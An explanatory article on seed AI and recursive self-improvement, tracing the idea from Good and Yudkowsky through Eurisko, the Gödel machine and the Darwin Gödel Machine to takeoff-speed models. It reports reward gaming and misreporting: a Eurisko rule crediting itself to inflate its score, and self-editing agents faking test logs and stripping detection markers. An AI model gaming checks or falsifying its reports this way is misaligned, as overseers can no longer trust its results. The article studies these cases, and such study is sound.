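# Seed AI and the Risks of Selling Its Precursor Technologies

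## What is a seed AI, and what is a precursor technology?

A seed AI is a general AI that starts with limited ability and gains the rest by redesigning itself. Its programmers write only the first version, which then improves its own design. Each improved version does the same, and if all goes to plan, the result is far more capable than anything the programmers could have written by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, coined the term in the late 1990s. Nobody has yet built a seed AI that completes this process.

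A project to build a seed AI needs money for years before the AI can do what its makers want. A precursor technology is a component or weaker version of a self-improving AI that works, and that its makers can sell, before the full system exists. A code-writing model is one example. Sales could fund the rest of the work, but they could also give rivals the same technology or pull the project toward whatever customers want, so the decision to sell affects safety as much as business.

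Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system gets better at improving itself, so that each gain helps produce the next. A program that speeds up its own code once and then can't speed it up any further has improved itself, but not recursively.

A hard takeoff is an AI's rise from roughly human ability or below to far above it in days, weeks or months, too fast for people to adjust. The time limit has never been exact. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length essay on how to give such an AI benevolent goals, puts it at "days or hours" in the glossary and "weeks or hours" in a table where months count as slow.

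### From Good's machine to the seed

The argument behind seed AI is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had described the mechanism by 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Alan Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip us.

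Good wanted the machine built, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Many retellings of his best-known passage, which Gizmodo reprints, omit its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument does not explain how to build the first machine, which would already outperform everyone at everything. He thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The argument also leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long each would take.

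Yudkowsky proposed a lower starting point. In September 1998 he told a futurists' mailing list about a half-finished manuscript, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". He credited the philosopher Max More with provoking it. More was certain that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically smarter.

In a reply posted the same evening, *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that the threshold is the point at which a program understands its own architecture, meaning how its parts fit together to produce its abilities, rather than the point at which it reaches human level. Such a program can add new abilities and optimise old ones. He expected a long stall before this point and then a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human ability and pass it quickly. A program at human level would combine human-style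 thinking with a computer's speed, which he took to be more than further self-improvement requires.

Yudkowsky also stated the strongest version of More's doubt. All humans have about the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might reflect a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind. He answered that brains do not redesign themselves, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a system that does. He still accepted that a shortage of computing power could hold a seed AI at human level for up to ten years. He did not explain how he got that figure, and it seems to be a guess.

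Good's machine had to be superhuman at everything before the loop could start, but Yudkowsky's only had to be competent at redesigning itself and general enough to understand what it was redesigning. His notice for a later version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, summarized this as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In May 2001 he split the manuscript into *Creating Friendly AI*, which covered goals, and *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which covered the design of the mind itself.

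### How a weak program could help build itself

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest account, defining a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It appeared in print in a 2007 book, so some later writers credit the term to Yudkowsky (2007). Its tone is more sober than that of the 1998 posts.

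Its central admission is that the AI's intelligence is supposed to help build the AI, but at first it has hardly any. An early system would understand only small parts of itself, and only where the programmers supplied a clear measure of success. Yudkowsky sketched how its contribution might grow. Initially, a programmer with the AI does no better than a programmer with an optimising compiler, which rewrites code to run faster without changing what it does. Later the AI improves a handful of its components, which is useful mainly as a sign of progress. Then it takes over a real share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. After that it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well.

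A program less able than its programmers can still be useful to them, as compilers show. A skilled person can beat a compiler on a short, critical stretch of code, but hardly anyone writes machine code by hand, because a compiler quickly and tirelessly handles the whole program. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have the same advantage on larger design questions. He also proposed giving it a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, and likened human programmers to painters with no visual cortex. With such a sense, an AI might outprogram people well before it matched them in general ability.

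Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human knowledge grows faster over time because knowing things makes it easier to learn more, but the brains doing the learning have stayed essentially the same for fifty thousand years. He called this weak self-improvement. Strong self-improvement is recursive because the gains feed back into whatever is doing the improving. He did not conclude that growth must be fast. He wrote that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", that the programmers would at first contribute far more than the AI, and that nobody knew where open-ended improvement would begin.

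### Two meanings of "minimal"

People often describe a seed AI as minimal, and they can mean two different things by it.

The term "seed AI" can imply that the program begins with little ability. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong describes a first version with minimal intelligence that would work up to human level and beyond over many rounds of self-improvement. The term can also imply that the program has only the features self-improvement needs. Such a program would not need to write pleasant letters or recognise faces unless doing so helped it redesign itself.

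A system can have low ability without having few parts, and vice versa. Yudkowsky warned that "primitive" does not mean architecturally simple. He expected the seed to be complete but stupid, with many parts, because he thought general intelligence came from many specialised subsystems working together. He was also wary of removing features that look irrelevant, because the rest of the system may depend on them. Face recognition, for example, seems like something only humans need, but some evidence suggested that the same brain tissue supports fine visual expertise of every kind.

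A seed AI may need general intelligence to improve itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told designers to plan, as a safety margin, for self-modifying systems that build themselves up without it. A year later he thought general cognition was the best strategy and probably a prerequisite, though he conceded that evolution had managed without it. If general ability is needed, a very small seed is unlikely to work, and anyone who builds a working seed will already have solved most of the problem of AGI.

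### A seed and a product

A seed AI differs most from a commercial product in the second sense of "minimal". Companies add what customers will pay for, such as more languages, a pleasant manner, reliability and low running costs, and they want the product's behaviour to stay the same from day to day. The makers of a seed AI care about a single output, the next version, and they want the program to change. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* describes the goal as a machine that could guide humanity through the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The project had no customers in the ordinary sense, though Yudkowsky's earlier *The Plan to Singularity* proposed using products to help fund the work.

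In late 1998 Billy Brown, a participant on the same mailing list, asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He proposed a powerful tool that would keep most of Yudkowsky's design but leave out the dangerous parts. The program would pursue a single goal and stop when it was done. It would not be fully aware of itself, and it could write and modify other programs but not its own running code. Brown conceded that it would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but he expected that people could build it much sooner, perhaps soon enough to enhance human abilities before an AI took over.

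Brown's version is easier to sell and probably safer, but he listed "writing better AIs" among its uses. If someone gives such a tool its own code to improve and installs the result, the self-improvement loop is complete except that a person does the installing. Whether the program is a tool or a seed AI then depends on how people use it as well as how they wrote it.

### Kinds of precursor technology

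Precursors fall into three groups, according to how they relate to the finished system.

Some precursor technologies are parts of the improvement loop. To improve an AI, someone has to write a change, run an experiment and judge the result, and there is now software for each of these jobs. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how coding agents first wrote and edited whole files, and then autonomous agents began to run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Automatic graders judge the results. These are test suites that check whether a program works, or AI models that score the output of other models. Without a dependable grader, the loop cannot distinguish improvements from mistakes. Graders also match the clear measures of success that Yudkowsky thought an early seed AI would need from its programmers.

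Other precursors are weaker versions of a complete seed AI. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. The agent keeps an archive of its past versions, alters some of them, and tests the new versions on programming benchmarks. Sakana found that it did better than versions that lacked either self-improvement or the open-ended archive. A system like this has the complete self-improvement loop on a small scale, and a buyer could use the resulting agent simply as a programmer.

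Enabling tools, such as software that arranges the circuits on a new chip, are components of a seed AI only in a loose sense, because they improve what the AI runs on. Yudkowsky listed the ability to absorb new hardware among a machine's main advantages over people. He reckoned that human evolution took five million years to increase prefrontal brain capacity about sixfold, and that computing power, at the rate it was then getting cheaper, would increase sixfold in 3.9 years. He added that an impressive result might attract funding for hundreds of times more computing power, which would make money a direct input to self-improvement.

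Selling tools does not necessarily bring a seed AI closer. Yudkowsky called "tool-level AI", meaning programs whose behaviour the programmers specify or which learn in a single domain, highly overrated as a step toward seed AI. He also regretted that researchers had not reused the self-modifying rules of Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, even as a stand-alone tool. His doubt about tools applies well to chip-layout software but much less to today's code-writing models, which companies derive from general models and which AI developers use to build the next ones.

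### From "seed AI" to "RSI"

Few people now use Yudkowsky's term "seed AI". The title of Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses both the old term and the one that was replacing it. In 2021 an editor flagged the Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* wiki page as out of date because it still described the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, as trying to build a seed AI. On Wikipedia, "Seed AI" redirects to *Recursive self-improvement*.

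The newer term, "RSI", is broader because it names a process that many things could undergo, whereas "seed AI" names a thing that someone sets out to build. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, still distinguishes the two. Its entry says that any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself, but a seed AI is one whose designers made self-improvement its main way of gaining intelligence. The entry also predicts that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for it. A neural network's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, not in readable source code that the program could revise line by line. In current use, then, RSI usually means that an AI helps to build and train its successor. Anthropic describes the final stage, "closing the loop", as Claude continuously improving future versions of itself, and dates it only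 "20XX?".

The definition has also loosened to allow more human involvement. An older version of the Wikipedia article required an "early or weak" AGI that improves itself without human intervention. Companies now apply the term to research programmes with many human researchers and strong models. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that people still choose what the AI should improve and check the code it writes, and that current AI falls short of real RSI because it judges its own work poorly. The closest stage on Yudkowsky's 2002 scale is the one where the AI does a large share of the labour and the programmers still set the direction.

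## How can a program improve itself?

A program that improves itself has to propose a change to its own workings and judge whether the change helps. Proposing a change is fairly easy, because any program that can reach its own files can alter them. Judging it is harder, and the best-known designs differ mainly in how they do this. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University around 1980, kept running scores and relied on Lenat's opinion. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, changes itself only after proving mathematically that the change is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 makes the change first and then runs programming tests to judge it.

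### Eurisko: rules that edit rules

Lenat developed Eurisko in response to the limits of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which he wrote for his doctorate. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for example that a concept with few examples is worth making more general. By altering and combining concepts, it arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's new concepts that were worthwhile then fell from 62.5% to below 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics for sets worked poorly for numbers, and AM had no way to write better ones. He designed Eurisko so that it could work on its heuristics too.

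Eurisko stores every concept as a record with named slots. The record for a type of weapon has slots for the damage it does, the class of thing it belongs to, and its "worth" on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a record, with slots for the conditions under which it applies and the actions it takes. A heuristic that can alter records can therefore alter heuristics, including itself. The program keeps a rated list of tasks. It takes the top one, collects the relevant heuristics, runs them, and records the results and how long the work took.

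Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, *EURISKO*, describes one such edit in full. A heuristic called H12 had a long record of use, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had worked many times, so Eurisko added "generalise H12" to its task list. It tried this by changing an AND to an OR in the quick test of whether H12 might apply. The altered rule passed its quick test more often but was relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade swapping AND for OR in a rule's conditions, and another forbade generalising the quick test at all. Eurisko followed these rules only some of the time while it counted their results, and eventually kept the ban on swapping and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

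Edits like this had failed for years. Lenat first wrote each heuristic as two large blocks of code, an IF part and a THEN part, some over a page long, and a small change nearly always broke the code. He gradually split the blocks into many kinds of small slot, each for one sort of test or action, until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, a good share of the edits produced working rules. Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat came to think that a suitable way of writing rules down mattered even more than finding new ones.

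Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. Lenat, who had never played the game, typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a sensible starting fleet of twenty big ships. The program then fought simulated battles, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. After about 1,300 hours of computing it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. At the national tournament in 1981 nearly everyone else brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each, and most of Eurisko's opponents gave up within minutes. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and completely unarmoured. Johnson reports that the organisers then asked Lenat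 not to come back.

Lenat admitted that much of this was skill at finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next power of ten below, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them, so the first hit left enough crew. Every morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

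Eurisko also designed microchip components with three-dimensional layouts, a field so new that it had no experts. With the Stanford engineer James Gibbons as adviser, it found a simple device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported three experiments and some novel designs in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets had. Eurisko did best where nobody had searched before and a simulation could quickly check an idea. It did less well in set theory and number theory, which people had already explored thoroughly. It considered a thousand new concepts there, about 200 of them interesting, but found no powerful new heuristic specific to either subject.

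One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote reached a worth score of 999, and it took Lenat some time to see why. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such tricks very hard to stop because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually protected a small layer of code from the rules. The same problem comes back in every later design, because a rising score no longer means improvement if the program can edit whatever scores it.

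### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's gains tapered off, and by the mid-1980s Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained in *CYC* that they took this approach because work on learning programs, including Lenat's own, had convinced them that such programs have trouble scaling up "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge".

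Ken Haase at MIT rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko, and in *Discovery Systems* (1987) he argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to make further discoveries. His best example is the AM rule that led to numbers. The rule turned lists of the same length into one standard list, and Lenat named the results "Numbers". But it could recognise only a handful of simple ways to group lists, and its own products had no structure for it to work on, so it made this discovery once and never fired again.

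In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI that anyone had built. He said it "ran out of steam" because its edits were either blind or made by simple mechanical rules, so each improvement led to too few others. He thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that guides a designer's search.

Haase has the most direct evidence because he had rebuilt the mechanism, though his clearest case comes from AM. The explanations are also compatible, since a program with more knowledge might make better edits and write them in a more reusable form. Outsiders could do little to test any of this until late 2023, when White_Flame described finding the code in old Stanford archives in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs on modern machines.

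Eurisko could change its heuristics, its slots and its task lists, but not its protected layer, programming language or hardware. Lenat even stored its main control loop as editable records, but the program introduced bugs every time it altered that loop, which he blamed partly on its poor grasp of programming. Eurisko had no trained model to retrain. Nearly everything it knew was in readable rules, so editing those rules meant editing its own competence. Its structure is closer to Yudkowsky's seed than that of most later systems, but it fell short in ability because it barely understood the code it was changing.

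### The Gödel machine: change only with proof

Eurisko had to test an edit to determine whether it was useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that edits itself only after proving that the edit is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous result depends on formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine contains an ordinary problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. Both belong to one body of code, and all of that code is open to change. The machine's aim is to maximise its utility, which Schmidhuber typically defined as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its working life:

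u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, s is the machine's current state (including its code), and Env is the state of its surroundings. E means the average over what might happen.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it assumes to be true. They describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the computing resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, what is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. From these it tries to prove a "target theorem", which states that running a candidate replacement program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the searcher.

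The target theorem compares a rewrite with leaving the code as it is, and a machine that leaves its code alone goes on searching and might find something better later. Suppose that one rewrite makes the machine 10% faster but erases the routine that would have doubled its speed an hour later. If the old code is worth more over the machine's whole life, the target theorem is false and the machine will not make the switch. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that any change the Gödel machine makes to itself is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources, whereas Eurisko could settle on a change that was good only for the moment.

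### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The simplest searcher would list every possible proof in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with length. With ten choices at each step, there are 10^50 candidate proofs of 50 steps. Schmidhuber's searcher instead lists short programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't add an invalid step. Schmidhuber showed that the search time grows no faster than it has to, up to a constant factor. The constant can be enormous, but he expected the machine to try to reduce it.

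A cleverer search does not help if the proof doesn't exist. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore miss some real improvements even with unlimited computing power, and with limited computing power it must also miss those whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber's answer was that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That seems too quick, because people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them.

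The worse difficulty in practice is that the theorem must cover all the reward the machine will ever collect in its environment, and for most interesting changes nobody can write down the axioms that would settle it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code. The effect depends on the task and on how its makers trained the AI, so even a tool that seems sure to help may suit one set-up and confuse the AI in another. A much better theorem prover would shorten the search but would not supply the missing axioms. The method suits changes whose effects follow from the code alone, such as a faster routine that gives the same answers.

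In theory, a Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, but not its hardware. If its problem solver contained a neural network, the machine could retrain it after proving that this was worthwhile. No later design allows as much self-modification. But the proof guarantees an improvement only as measured by the utility function the designers wrote, so a machine with a badly chosen one would use proven changes to pursue the wrong goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best known of those dropped the requirement for proof.

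### The Darwin Gödel Machine: change, then test

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom now work at the company Recursive, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The first agent's scaffold had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

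1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of agents. The odds rise with an agent's test score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature. It then receives that proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
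4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 generations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects, and they used a version whose tasks people had checked were solvable. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents added finer-grained editing tools, learned to make several attempts at a task, and had a model choose the best one.

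On SWE-bench the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a gap is expected when a search picks its winner by a noisy score on a few tasks, and the SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, even after better agents existed. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which is the best evidence here that the full system's gains also made it better at improving itself. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad edit held back every later version. The archive let the full system recover from such edits, and the winning agent's ancestry includes two drops in score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports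 a score of 39.7% for a greedy variant of the search, also below the full system's.

Some of the gains carried over to new tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The system also gamed its measures. Sakana AI described agents that wrote fake log entries for tests they had not run, which later versions took as evidence that their code worked. When the researchers tried to reduce such inventions, using special markers in the logs to detect them, some agents removed the markers and so appeared to have solved the problem. Lenat's program Eurisko had gamed its measures in a similar way. Sakana's researchers could trace the tampering because the archive keeps every agent's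 ancestry, and they kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits.

The agent could change any part of its own scaffold, but not the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The model stayed frozen.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, appeared at about the same time and also edits its own code, but without an open-ended archive. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a rise from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems over 15 rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, chooses parents by both their own results and those of their descendants. It reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

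The highest scores come from a system that learns by comparing attempts. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit itself after studying its attempts at several tasks at once, or after studying how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores for Liu and colleagues, almost certainly from this system, of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

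These scores aren't a fair ranking of the systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a 2026 model would score higher without any self-improvement. The test sets also differ, and on a set of 60 tasks, one extra solution adds 1.7 points. A larger gain from the same model on the same tasks would show progress in self-improvement, but the final scores alone don't measure that gain.

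Other successors can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as the Gödel Agent could in 2024. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task. To guard against gaming, a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

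### Improving the scaffold and improving the model

Nearly all of these systems search for better scaffolds. Scaffold edits are cheap, and people can read them line by line. Improving the model itself requires training, which costs far more and changes billions of numbers that people can't read the same way.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how the two interact. They put different models into the starting scaffold and into the evolved one, and tested them on SWE-bench:

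| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The models perform similarly with the poor scaffold but very differently with the good one. The scaffold seems to determine how much of a model's ability gets used, up to a limit set by the model. The evolved scaffold was developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may partly explain why OpenAI's o3-mini gained least. Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 added 9.5 points because Anthropic had trained a better model; the self-improving loop contributed nothing to that gain.

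The Darwin Gödel Machine has the self-improvement loop of a seed AI, but nearly all its intelligence comes from a model it can't change. It can keep improving only while its scaffold fails to use some of the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this limit and imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models. They left that for future work because training a model takes a lot of computing and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

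## Would a small self-improving system advance quickly?

A self-improving program can stall, as Eurisko did, or speed up, depending on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor.

### The threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first artificial reactor at a k of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

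The neutron level in Fermi's pile grew slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of earlier fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could work this out beforehand because he understood uranium. Someone who had only watched the earlier readings, which rose a little and levelled off each time the team pulled a control rod out further, would have had no warning.

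For an AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement pays for. Yudkowsky described what might happen at different values:

- Below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems get exponentially harder, so an AI that spends w units of work on itself gains only about log(w), and reinvesting that gain soon adds almost nothing.
- Slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and people have some time to react.
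- Far above 1, an AI that can quickly reinvest its gains, for example by rewriting its code or acquiring more computers, pulls away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky expected the last of these. His main evidence was that our ancestors' brains kept improving without needing exponentially more natural selection. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it. He also repeated his earlier point that people, unlike an AI, could never use their discoveries to improve their own brains.

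This is evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which is a different problem from an AI improving its own code. Yudkowsky himself warned that a problem's difficulty for evolution may not match its difficulty for engineers, who easily made wheels although evolution never did. Software could also be harder to improve than brains were.

### How little ability might be enough

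Good's argument started from a machine that was better than people at everything, but Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could start with far less. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence. By one estimate, this took between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them much more cleverly.

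An AI might succeed with an approach between natural selection and a computer scientist's work, making cruder improvements than the scientist would but many more of them. It could also use each improvement immediately in the search for the next, whereas evolution did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation.

Yudkowsky then tried to set limits on how capable an AI must be to set off an intelligence explosion. Running an optimising compiler on itself repeatedly does not set one off, so the AI needs to be better than that. It may need to be much better, since mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. For an upper limit, he imagined an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any person and exploring many lines of work at once. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His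 median guess was well above an improved compiler and significantly below the fast von Neumann, and he admitted it rested mostly on ignorance.

### Hanson's tool company

The economist Robin Hanson had argued the other side in blog posts in November and December 2008, later published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others, and it wants millions to fund a burst of mutual improvement. It might sell some minor patents on the way, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

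The possible returns are so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that large. Tools improve other tools all the time, but by his count at most three bursts of such improvement in history were big and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood what those tools would look like long before others did, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever advance quickly by improving its own tools, Engelbart's had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s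 and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use it. A company that keeps its improvements secret gives up most of that help. Yudkowsky later described the same view in terms of the AIs' incentives. If an AI gains far more by selling an innovation to many others than by using it alone, few innovations will stay secret, and no single AI can get far ahead of the economy it trades with. He compared this to the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers and spends the money on other people's books.

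Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. He asked how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of whatever produces its next output. A better mouse saves a programmer some time but does not change the programmer's brain. He also wrote that he would be highly skeptical of a company like UberTool if it talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who really believed in its plan would not act that way.

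Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought this was most likely if there were only a few secretive projects whose designs were too different for them to exchange improvements. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared ideas, and that this had moved him somewhat toward Hanson's view. The evidence since then is mixed. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but their models are neural networks of broadly the same design, so good ideas are worth copying when they get out.

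### A model of the feedback

Economists who study this question have turned Yudkowsky's threshold into a formula. They start from a standard model of how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is the level of AI software. Doubling A means roughly that the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. L is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely make twice as much progress.

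Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to software research, is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

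Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). With β = 0.5, two values of λ that differ only modestly lead to opposite results:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for ten doublings, in units of the first | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Time for all further doublings, in units of the first | about 15 | no limit |

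The figure of 15 is the sum 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.933). Taken literally, this sum means the software becomes infinitely good after a finite time, but real software would reach some limit first.

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the project in the table with r = 0.8 gets there in less than twice the time. When r is near the threshold, the length of the first doubling matters about as much as whether r is above or below it.

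Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that first step in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They work with Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They modelled an AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, they estimated that software progress would then run 2 to 32 times faster than it had recently, with a median of 8. They assumed a recent doubling time of three months, so at the median the first doubling would take about eleven days. Starting at that pace, the thousandfold gain takes under three months with r = 1.2 and a little over five with r = 0.8. Either might count as a hard takeoff, though in the slower case progress decelerates throughout.

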